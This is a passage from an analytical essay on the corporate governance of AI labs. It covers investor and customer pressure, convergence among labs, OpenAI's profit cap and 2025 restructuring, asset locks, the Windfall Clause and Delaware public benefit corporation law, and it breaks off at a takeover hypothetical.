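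*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against scattered shareholders, from whom they had little to fear while they were private. The danger came instead from what the chapter calls "superstakeholders", the staff and suppliers who provide something scarce and also own a share of future profits. An ordinary supplier wants a stable customer that pays its bills, but one that also owns a share of the profits has reason to favor riskier plans, because it collects part of the gain if they succeed. The chapter applies this argument to Altman's return but acknowledges that doing so is speculative, since nobody outside the board knows what it was thinking.

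This is resource dependence combined with ownership, and it describes Amazon and Google's position at Anthropic fairly well. Broadcom's loans are closer to the ordinary case, since a lender gains little when a bold bet pays off. But the chapter appeared before Anthropic listed, and ordinary shareholders matter more now. They can't sell the company to a hostile bidder while the founders control the votes. Anthropic's directors also have a legal duty to weigh the public benefit, which makes the mistaken belief about maximizing returns harder to hold. A falling share price could still hurt Anthropic by making new capital more expensive and shares less attractive as pay.

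The chapter also describes ways to raise money without creating more superstakeholders. One is a bond that the company need not repay if it meets its social goals. Another is low-interest debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission. The conversion would dilute the other owners, which gives them a reason to resist drift. Both need buyers who will accept a lower return for a social purpose, and according to the chapter there are probably too few of them. There are almost certainly too few to fund commitments approaching $900 billion.

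### Customers, bargaining power and the cost of refusing money

Customers may put more pressure on a lab than its investors do. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Rijo reports that about 250 customers each brought in more than $10 million over the previous year. None of them is likely to have Google's leverage, but a lab would quickly notice the loss of a few dozen. Some customers will want caution where their own interests are at risk, as when a bank wants a model that won't leak its records, but they have less reason to pay for protecting people outside their business.

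Customers and investors are hard to separate here because large fixed bills make each customer matter more. In June, Anthropic's customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of future business. That is roughly one dollar for every 80 that Anthropic has promised to others, based on commitments it disclosed later. The company is trying to narrow the gap with multi-year contracts that customers can't cancel. It also plans its own data centers, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, which would reduce its reliance on cloud companies but not on chip suppliers.

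A lab that investors compete to fund can also set terms. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) describes strong demand for shares that gave buyers little power over the company. This is good evidence that money does not always buy control. But even Anthropic, popular as it was, accepted revenue targets from Google. Popularity can also fade, and OpenAI had to lower the sum it was seeking this fall. A lab can negotiate its best terms before it signs, but the obligations last for years.

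The hardest objection to answer is that an organization that refuses the money may fail at its mission altogether. Compartamos could have grown more slowly and reached many of the same borrowers later. But an AI lab that falls behind may never regain its influence over how others build AI, so it has a reason to match its rivals' spending. The objection is weaker as a defense of any particular deal, because it justifies raising enough to stay relevant but sets no upper limit. When Anthropic filed to go public, it still had about $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, so it was not close to running out of money. Shrinking would have been much harder, because it owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276 billion over the next decade whether or not it uses their servers.

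## Why rival labs come to resemble each other

Labs with different founders, promises and investors now do much the same things. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all sell a chatbot, and all three have at some point been public benefit corporations. Dependence on funders doesn't explain this similarity, because it only accounts for the pressure on each lab separately.

Sociologists call this kind of convergence institutional isomorphism, the tendency of organizations in one field to grow alike through coercion, imitation and shared professional norms. The idea comes from DiMaggio and Powell (2000), in *The iron cage revisited*, first published in 1983. They described how managers who try to change their organizations, each for sensible reasons, end up making them more similar.

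### Coercion, imitation and professional norms

Coercive pressure comes from a government, funder or other powerful body that can punish an organization for being different. *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity* (Harrison, 2024) recounts one of the cases behind the theory, the New York public television station WNET. The station relied on government money, which the Reagan administration had cut sharply, so it could not risk upsetting its critics in Washington. Consultants advised it to replace its many small, autonomous departments with a more top-down structure, and it came to resemble other broadcasters.

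In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, a lecture on the article's history, Powell (2023) concedes that coercive isomorphism sounds like resource dependence. The two ideas overlap, but resource dependence predicts that an organization will yield to its own suppliers, whereas coercive isomorphism predicts that organizations facing the same suppliers or regulators will come to look alike.

The obvious candidates for coercing AI labs into becoming alike are cloud companies and stock exchanges. Microsoft owns shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic and rents servers to both. Nasdaq has been less demanding than one might expect. Anthropic kept its unusual classes of shares and listed as a "controlled company", which excuses it from some of the exchange's rules on independent directors. The clearest case of coercion at a lab preserved a difference between it and its rivals. After discussions with the attorneys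 general of California and Delaware, OpenAI (2025) announced that its nonprofit would keep control of the business.

Managers are most likely to copy organizations that seem successful when nobody knows what works. *Customization Or Conformity?* examined how more than 2,700 American hospitals adopted total quality management, a set of methods for finding and fixing recurring problems. Early adopters tailored the methods to their own needs to become more efficient, while later adopters took the standard version and gained legitimacy, meaning that others saw them as properly run.

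OpenAI's choice of legal form has something in common with the later hospitals' choices. Altman told employees in May 2025 that public benefit corporations (PBCs) had become "the standard for-profit structure for other AGI labs" and named Anthropic and xAI, although xAI had already given up that status. OpenAI's earlier announcement, *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission*, gave a more practical reason, that the form would let it raise capital on "conventional terms like others in this space". Imitation and investor pressure are hard to separate here because investors prefer familiar terms, which are the ones other labs use.

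It is less clear that the labs copied one another's products. Claude and Grok both came out within about a year of ChatGPT, but Anthropic and xAI were building language models anyway, and ChatGPT had shown that people wanted to talk to one.

Organizations absorb professional norms through the people they hire. Hwang and Powell (2009), in *The Rationalization of Charity*, studied a random sample of charities in the San Francisco Bay Area and found that those run by full-time, paid managers made more use of strategic plans, independent audits, quantitative evaluation and consultants. Such managers commission audits without being forced to, because they learned earlier in their careers that well-run organizations have them.

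The labs have hired managers of this kind. In 2024 OpenAI hired Sarah Friar, who had once worked at Goldman Sachs, as its finance chief, and Anthropic hired Krishna Rao, who had worked at Blackstone and Airbnb, for the same job. Some evidence suggests that recruits bring their old employers' habits with them. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* (Boxenbaum and Jonsson, 2017), a review of research on the theory, describes a bank that imitated highly prestigious firms and those from which it had recruited executives.

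But professionals can also hold a change back. The same review cites a study that found mutual fund companies with a strong group of financial analysts were much slower to offer index funds, which went against the analysts' norms. A lab's safety researchers might resist a rushed product launch for similar reasons, if they have enough influence.

### Copying rivals or falling behind them

All of this may matter less than competition. Powell now puts competition first. He argues that where it is fierce and survival depends on performance, organizations in the same niche grow alike anyway, and that his three pressures matter mainly where competition is weaker. Competition among AI labs is fierce. Perhaps labs that refuse to sell products can't pay for computing and fall behind the frontier. Through this competitive selection, the remaining labs would resemble each other even if none had copied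 another.

There is also a duller possibility, which is that each lab worked out for itself that it needed revenue.

Several kinds of evidence would help to tell these explanations apart:

- **Who changes.** Under selection, uncommercial labs fail or shrink while the survivors stay much as they were. Under imitation, healthy labs change course.
- **What they share.** A chatbot brings in money, so rivals could arrive at one separately. Similar committees or similar mission statements do little to win customers, so they point to imitation or shared norms.
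- **What happens to the odd one out.** If a lab that stays different does just as well, selection can't be very strong.

Timing is weaker evidence of motive than the hospital study suggests. Boxenbaum and Jonsson cite later work that found early and late adopters alike wanted both efficiency and legitimacy, so a lab that adopts a practice late may still have good practical reasons.

OpenAI's two changes of legal structure probably had different causes. When it created its for-profit arm in 2019, it was changing course rather than failing, and it said no existing legal structure suited it. It therefore had little to copy and seems to have reached its own conclusion about money. By 2025 it was citing other labs as the standard, which looks more like imitation.

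The evidence for selection is thinner, because there have been few frontier labs and they haven't existed for long. The Allen Institute for AI has survived without commercializing, but it doesn't compete to build the most powerful systems. DeepMind and xAI each ended up inside a larger company, which fits selection. Selection can also matter without a lab failing, since its leaders may start selling products because they expect to fail otherwise. The need to compete seems to explain why labs sell products at all, and imitation explains some of the legal and financial forms they chose.

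### How alike the labs really are

Organizations in one field can also become less alike. Kraatz and Zajac (1996), in *Exploring the Limits of the New Institutionalism*, followed 631 private liberal arts colleges from 1971 to 1986. Many added vocational and professional courses, largely in response to student demand and local economic conditions, although new institutional theory predicted that they would keep to the liberal arts and copy their most prestigious peers. The colleges diverged and generally ignored the prestigious ones. Their enrollment and survival didn't suffer, and often improved.

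This is strong evidence against a general law of convergence, but organizations can drift from their missions without copying each other. A liberal arts college may be doing so if it starts teaching accounting because applicants ask for it. Differences between labs therefore can't show that they have kept to their missions.

Boxenbaum and Jonsson point out that few researchers have tested whether organizations converge, and that those who have tested it disagree about what to measure. American schools, for instance, were more alike in their higher administration than at levels closer to the classroom. Organizations also sometimes adopt a structure for show and carry on as before, which Boxenbaum and Jonsson call decoupling. Companies that were late to adopt long-term pay plans for their chief executives were less likely to put the plans into practice. Two labs with the same legal form, or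 the same kind of safety committee, may therefore behave differently.

The labs' formal structures aren't especially alike. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) describes how Anthropic's shareholders and its trust divide the board, and *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) describes the structures of OpenAI and two newer labs.

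| Lab | Legal position | Who has the final say over the board or the lab |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation, not yet listed | A foundation appoints every director |
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation, listed | A trust elects three of seven directors and nominates a fourth, who needs the consent of a committee the founders are expected to control; shareholders, with the founders holding a majority of votes, elect three |
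| Google DeepMind | Part of a listed company | Google's parent company, Alphabet |
| xAI | Part of a listed company | SpaceX |
| Meta's AI laboratory | Part of a listed company | Meta |
| Allen Institute for AI | Nonprofit | Its own board |
| Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines | Founded as private companies | No body that can overrule investors for the sake of a mission |

OpenAI and Anthropic look broadly similar because each is a public benefit corporation in which a separate body chooses most or all of the directors, but they got there by different routes. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor who has written about both with Idan Reiter, told Gioino that OpenAI never really chose its arrangement. It started as a nonprofit and, when it needed money, adapted as far as that history allowed. Anthropic's founders could have picked any structure and chose this one. Simple copying doesn't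 explain either history very well.

The foundation and the trust are both mission guardians, bodies with no duty to maximize profit that can overrule investors to protect the mission. Fried and Reiter count only three for-profit businesses ever to have had one, and the third is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI to start Safe Superintelligence, and Mira Murati left to start Thinking Machines. Neither lab adopted a guardian. Both founders had been involved in OpenAI's crisis of November 2023, when Sutskever sat on the board that fired Altman and Murati briefly replaced him as chief executive.

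This fits the idea that AI labs are converging on the ordinary startup, in which founders and investors decide everything, and counts against the idea that they are converging on a special structure of their own. If so, OpenAI and Anthropic are exceptions, and their example has put other labs off or at least failed to attract them. Labs seem to be most alike in what they sell and how they raise money, and least alike in who has the power to stop them.

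### "If we hold back, a less careful rival will lead"

Lab leaders say they behave like their competitors because, if they held back, someone less careful would take the lead. OpenAI exists partly because of this argument. Not For Private Gain quotes an email from around the time of OpenAI's founding in which Altman wrote that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first".

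In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. In the new version, Anthropic (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would determine how fast the field moves, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research.

The argument begins with the claim that somebody will build very powerful AI whatever any one lab does. That is probably true by now, but it doesn't hold for all the labs together. Each lab is right that the others will keep building partly because the others reason the same way. An agreement or law covering all of them could change that.

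It also assumes that a lab would lose its influence by holding back, but that depends on how long it holds back. A lab that falls two months behind can probably still hire good researchers and advise governments, while one that falls two years behind may not be able to. The argument therefore works better against a long pause than against a few extra weeks of testing. Anthropic acknowledged in the February policy that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen".

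The case for staying ahead of a rival also assumes that the rival is less careful. Altman worried about Google, and Anthropic's founders thought they could be more careful than OpenAI. The labs can't all be more careful than one another, so outsiders need to compare how the labs test and release their models. Convergence weakens this assumption too, because if two labs take similar precautions and answer to similar investors, the public has little reason to care which is ahead.

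There is some good evidence that a lab at the frontier can make the whole field safer. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic was the first company to publish a responsible scaling policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within a year. This suggests that labs can copy each other's safety practices as well as their commercial ones. But they can also copy each other in loosening those practices, and GovAI worries that other companies will use Anthropic's revision of its policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

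Labs that join the race assume, usually without saying so, that their influence will do more good than their joining does harm. Yet every new lab gives the existing ones another rival to point to, and a lab that abandons its precautions to keep up becomes the kind of careless rival it warned about. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, asked in Ortutay's report whether Anthropic and OpenAI would rethink some of their guardrails as they face more competition, including from open-source Chinese models.

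Someone who cared only about the founding mission could still accept the argument as a reason to stay near the frontier, so it isn't merely an excuse. But that person would also press for rules that bind every lab, since these remove the disadvantage of being careful. They would share safety findings with competitors, because careless competitors are the problem, and keep any precaution that takes almost no time. When a lab cites its rivals only to justify what also makes it money, it is more likely to be presenting mission drift as strategy.

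Anthropic's record on this is mixed. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei complains that political institutions move far too slowly for AI, which is at least consistent with wanting governments to act on the whole industry. But Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the February revision dropped a commitment not to go ahead where doing so would be dangerous, and that Anthropic cited competition as the reason. By its own account, Anthropic did this before any rival had forced the choice. GovAI thinks that, on balance, being honest about such constraints is better than retaining commitments the company wouldn't follow. That is a fair defense of the announcement, but outsiders still lost a fixed point at which they could expect Anthropic to stop. The revision would turn into drift if Anthropic went ahead with a model that the old rule would have blocked, under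 commercial pressure and with no careless rival close behind.

The company's prospectus contains a more commercial version of the argument. Mowshowitz reads it as saying that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that its business will lose to rivals if it doesn't manage this. Losing customers is a different harm from leaving the public less safe, though both are reasons to move fast. If an equally careful lab were about to take the lead, for example, Anthropic would still have a commercial reason to race, even though its mission would give it little reason to.

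## Limits on what investors may take: profit caps and asset locks

Limiting what investors may take is one way to weaken a lab's commercial reasons to race, because its owners would gain little from winning.

A profit cap limits what an investor may receive, and everything above the limit goes to the mission. This should remove the temptation to chase enormous gains, since the investor wouldn't keep them. A dividend cap limits how much profit a company may pay its shareholders each year, so owners gain less from squeezing customers or cutting the social work. An asset lock legally requires an organization's assets to stay devoted to its purpose, even after a sale, conversion or closure. This removes the temptation to break up a valuable organization and divide the proceeds.

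### Community interest companies

Britain combined a dividend cap with an asset lock in the community interest company (CIC), a form Parliament created in 2004 for businesses that serve a community. A CIC may trade, borrow and issue shares, but it may not transfer assets for less than their market value, except to a charity or another CIC, or for the community's benefit. If it closes, shareholders can get back what the company received for their shares, and anything left goes to another organization with an asset lock.

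A CIC may pay private shareholders at most 35% of its distributable profits. Investors might get around this cap by lending money at an interest rate that rises with profits, so a second rule limits such interest to 20% of the loan each year.

The government has loosened these limits twice because they put off investors. At first, a shareholder's return on the price paid for a share could be no more than five percentage points above the Bank of England's base rate. The government raised that limit to 20% of the price in 2010 and abolished it in 2014, leaving only the 35% rule.

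Britain had more than 30,000 CICs by 2024, but most have no shares and are funded by sales, contracts and grants. The form's popularity with founders is therefore little evidence that investors will accept a dividend cap, and the two rounds of loosening suggest that many won't. An AI lab would find it especially hard to raise billions this way, because its investors mostly hope that their shares will grow in value.

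### Building societies and the members' reserves

British building societies had no asset lock, and many disappeared as a result. A building society takes savings and lends money to buy houses, and its savers and borrowers own it as members. Over generations the societies built up large reserves. A member who left took out only her own savings, so the reserves in effect belonged to future members.

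A 1986 British law let members of a building society vote to turn it into a company and receive free shares. One generation of members could therefore collect the wealth that earlier generations had left behind. Abbey National converted in 1989. Halifax, the largest society, followed in 1997 and gave shares to more than seven million people, typically worth well over £1,000 per person. "Carpetbaggers" opened small accounts at the remaining societies in the hope of a similar windfall, and some campaigned for conversion.

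In late 1997 Nationwide began to require new members to sign over any conversion windfall to charity, and other societies copied it. This charitable assignment clause worked as a private asset lock. It removed new members' financial reason to vote for conversion, though it did not prohibit conversion. Existing members could still keep any windfall, and in 1998 a motion to convert Nationwide failed only narrowly.

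The wave of building society conversions ended with Bradford & Bingley in 2000. The clauses probably helped end it, but most of the big societies had already converted by then, and several boards had also raised the minimum deposit for new accounts. None of the societies that converted survives as an independent bank.

A clause of this kind is easiest to adopt before anyone has much to lose by it. Once seven million people expect a windfall, they have to vote against their own financial interest to adopt the clause.

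### Blue Cross and the price of a charity

American charities have an asset lock. Their assets must stay in charitable use, so a charity that turns its business over to investors must receive fair value for it. Fair value is hard to determine, as the Blue Cross health insurers found in the 1990s.

Blue Cross plans began as nonprofits. In 1993 Blue Cross of California moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, and sold about a fifth of it on the stock market. It argued that the parent was still a nonprofit, so it had not converted and owed the public no special payment. Consumer groups and a state regulator disagreed. In 1996 the parent's stake, worth about $3 billion, went to two new health foundations, the California HealthCare Foundation and the California Endowment.

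There are two main ways to set the price. An appraiser can estimate future profits or compare the insurer with listed companies, but the managers who supply the forecasts may gain from a low figure. Alternatively, the foundation can receive shares and sell them over time. Its income depends on what buyers pay, so it benefits if the first estimate was too low. In 2003, Maryland's insurance commissioner rejected WellPoint's offer of more than $1.3 billion for the local plan, CareFirst, partly because he doubted the price was fair and partly because executives stood to collect large bonuses.

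A fair price doesn't guarantee that the money will be used for the original purpose. When New York's Empire Blue Cross went public in 2002, the legislature took 95% of the proceeds for the state and left 5% for a foundation.

In April 2025, a coalition of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations cited the health conversions when it asked California's attorney general to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025) rejected the comparison on the grounds that the nonprofit itself was not converting and would keep control of the business, and that the earlier cases rested on a statute about health facilities. The legal point may be right, but Blue Cross of California had also pointed to its surviving nonprofit parent, and the question of fair value remained. By then OpenAI had recruited Robert Ross, a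 former head of the California Endowment, to advise it on its charitable work.

### The arithmetic of OpenAI's cap

OpenAI's 2019 structure had both an asset lock and a profit cap. The nonprofit moved assets into the for-profit arm in exchange for a capped stake, at a value an independent appraiser had set. It also owned whatever remained after everyone else had reached their caps. OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, negotiated each cap separately, and expected later caps to be lower.

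An investor's payout under such a cap is the smaller of two numbers:

payout = min(share of profit, cap × investment)

Suppose an investor puts in $1 billion and is entitled to 10% of the profit the company distributes. A cap of 100 times the investment limits the investor's total payout to $100 billion, and a cap of seven times limits it to $7 billion.

| Total profit distributed | 10% share | Payout with a cap of 100 times | Payout with a cap of 7 times |
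|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion (low) | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| $200 billion (high) | $20 billion | $20 billion | $7 billion |
| $5 trillion (extreme) | $500 billion | $100 billion | $7 billion |

The higher cap has no effect until total profit passes $1 trillion. Below that point, the investor wants the same things as an ordinary shareholder. But in the extreme case, the cap sends $400 billion of this one investor's share to the nonprofit.

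TechCrunch pointed out in 2019 that someone who invested $10 million in OpenAI would reach the profit cap only after $1 billion in returns. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, wrote in an internal email that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and that she was not sure it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". GeekWire found the email among the exhibits in Elon Musk's lawsuit. Hood also expected Microsoft to earn far more from selling cloud computing to OpenAI than from its investment, and a profit cap doesn't limit income from such sales.

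The cap also did not relieve the pressure to earn revenue. Mira Murati testified that in 2022, when she was an OpenAI vice president, Altman told her a $100 million revenue target was important for keeping Microsoft's investment coming. Microsoft's returns were far below its cap, so the cap gave it no reason to want less revenue.

### How the cap changed

Few investors ever had the 100-times cap. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft was not part of the first round, and GeekWire found that Microsoft's $1 billion made up 85% of what the partners had contributed, so everyone else had put in about $176 million. The University of Michigan invested $20 million, and Pignolet, in The Detroit News, puts the contribution of Khosla Ventures and the Aphorism Foundation at $50 million. According to The Next Web, a court document lists a "target redemption value" of $2 billion for Michigan's stake. The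 article presents this as the stake's value, but it is exactly 100 times the investment, so it may be the ceiling in the original contract.

Later caps were much tighter. The post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* cites Altman as saying in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits". A January 2023 Microsoft board memo projected a return of $92 billion on a $13 billion investment, about seven times as much. GeekWire reports that a footnote in the memo described a 20% annual increase beginning in 2025. The post had already cited press reports of the same increase in the cap, so the $92 billion was most likely Microsoft's cap.

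That increase meant the cap was no longer fixed. At 20% a year, $92 billion becomes about $190 billion after four increases and $570 billion after ten. Few investments grow that fast for long, so the longer OpenAI took to pay out profits, the less likely the cap was to limit investors' returns. The public had no part in agreeing to the increase. OpenAI's investors could negotiate new terms with the company, whereas a CIC's investors have to persuade the government to change the law.

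The restructuring of October 2025 removed the caps, and everyone now holds ordinary shares. OpenAI valued the Foundation's 26% at about $130 billion, which implies that the whole company is worth about $500 billion. The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The price would have to grow by almost 17% a year to reach that level. OpenAI describes the extra shares as "significant" without giving a number.

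By the end of 2025 the Foundation's holdings had risen to about $167 billion ($140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to shares), according to the New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The nonprofit had begun that year with about $14 million on hand and a residual claim that was potentially worth a great deal but that it couldn't spend.

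### When the old cap would have paid more

Under OpenAI's old terms, the nonprofit would have received only what was left after investors and employees reached their caps. Let V be all the money that OpenAI ever distributes, and C the most that investors and employees could receive under those caps. The nonprofit would have received V − C, or nothing if V was smaller than C. Under the new terms, the Foundation gets 0.26V. The two amounts are equal when V − C = 0.26V, which gives V = C ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35C.

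Nobody outside OpenAI knows C. Microsoft's $92 billion and 100 times the early investors' $176 million come to about $110 billion, but that total omits employees and later investors, so the table uses several values. It assumes that the nonprofit was last in line to be paid, and it leaves out the warrant, the nonprofit's own capped stake and dilution from new share sales.

| Capped claims (C) | Total at which the two deals are equal | Old deal if V is $500 billion | Old deal if V is $5 trillion |
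|---|---|---|---|
| $110 billion | $149 billion | $390 billion | $4.89 trillion |
| $250 billion | $338 billion | $250 billion | $4.75 trillion |
| $500 billion | $676 billion | Nothing | $4.5 trillion |
| $1 trillion | $1.35 trillion | Nothing | $4 trillion |

The new deal gives the Foundation $130 billion in the first case and $1.3 trillion in the second, whatever the cap C is. Because the cap rises over time, the comparison becomes more favorable to the new deal. If C started at $500 billion, grew 20% a year for ten years and OpenAI then paid everything out at once, the old terms would be better for the Foundation only if the total payout exceeded about $4.2 trillion.

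How much the nonprofit gave up depends mostly on how likely an extreme success was, because its old claim paid off mainly in that case. The amount can't be read off the table using OpenAI's valuation at the time, about $500 billion, because a valuation is roughly an average over many possible futures. Suppose OpenAI has a one in ten chance of distributing $5 trillion and otherwise distributes nothing. The average is still $500 billion. With capped claims of $500 billion, the old deal is worth $450 billion on average to the nonprofit and the new one $130 billion. If OpenAI were instead certain to distribute exactly $500 billion, the old deal would be worth nothing. OpenAI wrote in 2019 that, if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and staff.

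### Whether the nonprofit should have agreed

OpenAI's main argument for removing the cap was that it could not otherwise raise enough money. It told California's attorney general in May 2025 that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because the structure did not offer ordinary, easily understood shares. Those who did invest had set conditions. *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (Feldman, Foulds and Pan, 2025) cites a report that the money OpenAI raised in October 2024 would turn into debt unless the company restructured within two years. GeekWire found that a later round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank also depended on the change.

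These conditions are better evidence than OpenAI's own account, because investors made their funding depend on them. But they don't show that OpenAI had to remove the cap entirely, since most investors would ask for unlimited returns if they thought they could get them. Microsoft had accepted capped returns on $13 billion, and OpenAI might have offered new investors a higher cap in a simpler contract, which would have left the most extreme gains with the public.

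The argument is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the cap hardly mattered. Investors had little reason to refuse to invest over a ceiling they thought was out of reach, and if they refused because they thought they might reach it, the nonprofit was giving up something valuable. Part of the explanation is that later investors had much lower caps than the first ones, and some may simply have disliked an unfamiliar contract.

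A better argument for the trade is that the nonprofit can raise money sooner. Taylor wrote that it now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". A residual claim might have paid nothing for decades, and money that arrives after a dangerous technology can't help anyone prepare for it. A foundation that cares about moderate outcomes as well as spectacular ones could reasonably give up part of its largest possible gain for a stake it can start to sell sooner.

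The case against the restructuring is that OpenAI had promised the largest gains to the public. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, argues that the nonprofit had a claim to most of the company's future profits and gave it up for far too little. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* summarizes his view that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half the shares. At a value of $500 billion, the difference between its 26% stake and half is $120 billion. The warrant restores some of the nonprofit's claim to the gains from extreme success, but outsiders can't tell how much without its full terms.

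Nobody had a reliable valuation of OpenAI. According to GeekWire, Morgan Stanley, which advised Microsoft, valued the company at $122 billion to $177 billion, and Goldman Sachs, which advised OpenAI, valued it at $353 billion. Investors then paid a price that implied $500 billion. Musk had offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit in February 2025, which OpenAI dismissed as a sham. Taking shares protected the Foundation, like the Blue Cross foundations before it, from a low estimate of the whole company, but not from receiving too small a percentage of it.

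In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the state agreed not to object to the deal, relying on OpenAI's representation that it was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. The memorandum contains no valuation, so it leaves open whether the terms were fair to the nonprofit.

On the evidence available, the nonprofit probably accepted too little if its directors still believed what OpenAI had said in 2019 about how successful it could be. That judgment would change if the capped claims were near $1 trillion, or if the warrant is more generous than it looks. In the exchange, OpenAI also gave up a promise that had reassured at least one donor. Musk, who in May 2026 lost his suit over the conversion, testified that the 2019 and 2021 investments had not troubled him because OpenAI had capped the returns, according to The Mendocino Voice.

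The asset lock held, in that the Foundation's shares remain charitable property, but it doesn't require the Foundation to spend the money. The Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations in 2025, a tiny fraction of its year-end assets. Its giving has since sped up. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) reports that the Foundation approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and has paid out several hundred million dollars of it. American private foundations generally have to distribute about 5% of their assets a year, which would be more than $8 billion for the OpenAI Foundation, but it is not legally a private foundation.

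### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies commit in advance to donate part of any profit so large that a company could not earn it without a fundamental breakthrough in AI. A lab could make this commitment without having a nonprofit parent. Unlike OpenAI's cap, the clause would apply to the company's profits rather than to each investor's return.

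The proposed donation works like an income tax, with brackets that depend on the company's annual profit as a share of world output:

| Part of annual profit, as a share of world output | Portion donated |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

World output is now roughly $120 trillion a year, so a company would owe nothing on about the first $120 billion of annual profit. O'Keefe and his co-authors give a hypothetical example set in 2060, in which world output is $268 trillion and one company earns $5 trillion. The company would owe about $24 billion in the 1% bracket and $464 billion in the 20% bracket, for a total of $488 billion.

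That is just under a tenth of the company's profit. A 26% shareholder would receive $1.3 trillion, so in this example OpenAI's present arrangement is much more generous than the clause. The old cap was even more generous at the highest profits, where the nonprofit would have received every additional dollar.

The clause is modest because companies have to be willing to sign it. The authors calculate that if a company in 2019 had a 1% chance of reaching such profits by 2060, the promise would have cost it about $649 million in present value, about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. They think American company law would allow the promise for the same reason it allows stock options, which cost a company little to grant but can become very valuable.

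One objection is that governments should tax windfall profits instead. O'Keefe and colleagues agree that taxation might be better overall, but a windfall clause needs only a company's consent rather than a political majority, and it could send money abroad, which a national tax usually wouldn't do. A company might also use accounting tricks to avoid paying, or refuse to pay at all. Careful drafting could help with the accounting tricks, but O'Keefe and colleagues concede that the clause alone probably can't solve the problem of refusal.

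OpenAI's experience suggests a third way for a company to escape such a promise, which is to renegotiate it. A company is most willing to promise away extreme profits while they look improbable, because it expects to give up little. As those profits become more likely, the company and its investors gain more from changing the terms. No leading lab appears to have signed a Windfall Clause. Such a promise would be worth most if the other party to the contract had no stake in the lab and needed nothing from it.

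## A public purpose written into company law, and who can enforce it

A contractual promise protects the public only while the other party insists on it. Founders can also write a social purpose into a company's charter, where it binds whoever runs the company later. Since 2013, Delaware has offered a corporate form for this, the public benefit corporation (PBC). How firmly the form binds OpenAI and Anthropic depends on what directors must do and who can sue them.

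### What the Delaware statute requires

Delaware's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires these companies to name at least one specific public benefit in their charters. The benefit can be any positive effect, or reduction of a negative one, on people or interests other than shareholders in their role as shareholders. The listed examples include artistic, religious, economic and technological effects, so almost any respectable purpose qualifies.

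Directors must weigh the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the named public benefit. An informed and disinterested decision meets this duty unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it. Courts judge ordinary business decisions in much the same way, and directors seldom fail the test. Owning shares in the company does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in making these decisions.

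Even a director who fails the test will rarely have to pay damages. Many Delaware companies' charters excuse directors from damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. A failure to balance counts as neither disloyalty nor bad faith unless the director had a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise. A plaintiff might still persuade a court to block a decision.

At least every two years, the company must give shareholders a statement of its public benefit objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, the facts about that progress, and an assessment of its success. The board chooses the objectives and standards. The company does not have to publish the statement or have an outsider check it.

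Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of a company's shares can sue over the balancing duty. At a listed company, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, 2% is about $17 billion, so only a few owners could sue. Anthropic's listing cut its threshold to $2 million, or about 20,600 shares at the first day's closing price. Going public may increase the pressure for profit, but it also lets far more shareholders challenge the board.

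The people the public benefit is meant to help have no such right, because the directors owe them no duty under these provisions. Someone harmed by an AI system might sue the lab under other laws, but not for striking the wrong balance.

Shareholders can also vote to give up PBC status. Delaware's original law required two-thirds of the shares to approve this. The law made it difficult to become a PBC too, because shareholders who objected to the change could demand a court-appraised price for their shares. Delaware dropped both rules in 2020. A company can now give up the status through an ordinary charter amendment, which the board proposes and a majority of the voting shares approves, unless the company's charter requires a larger majority.

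### A takeover offer far above the market price

Suppose a public benefit corporation's shares trade at $100, and a bidder who plans to cut safety testing offers $160 in cash. The directors believe the bidder would harm the public.

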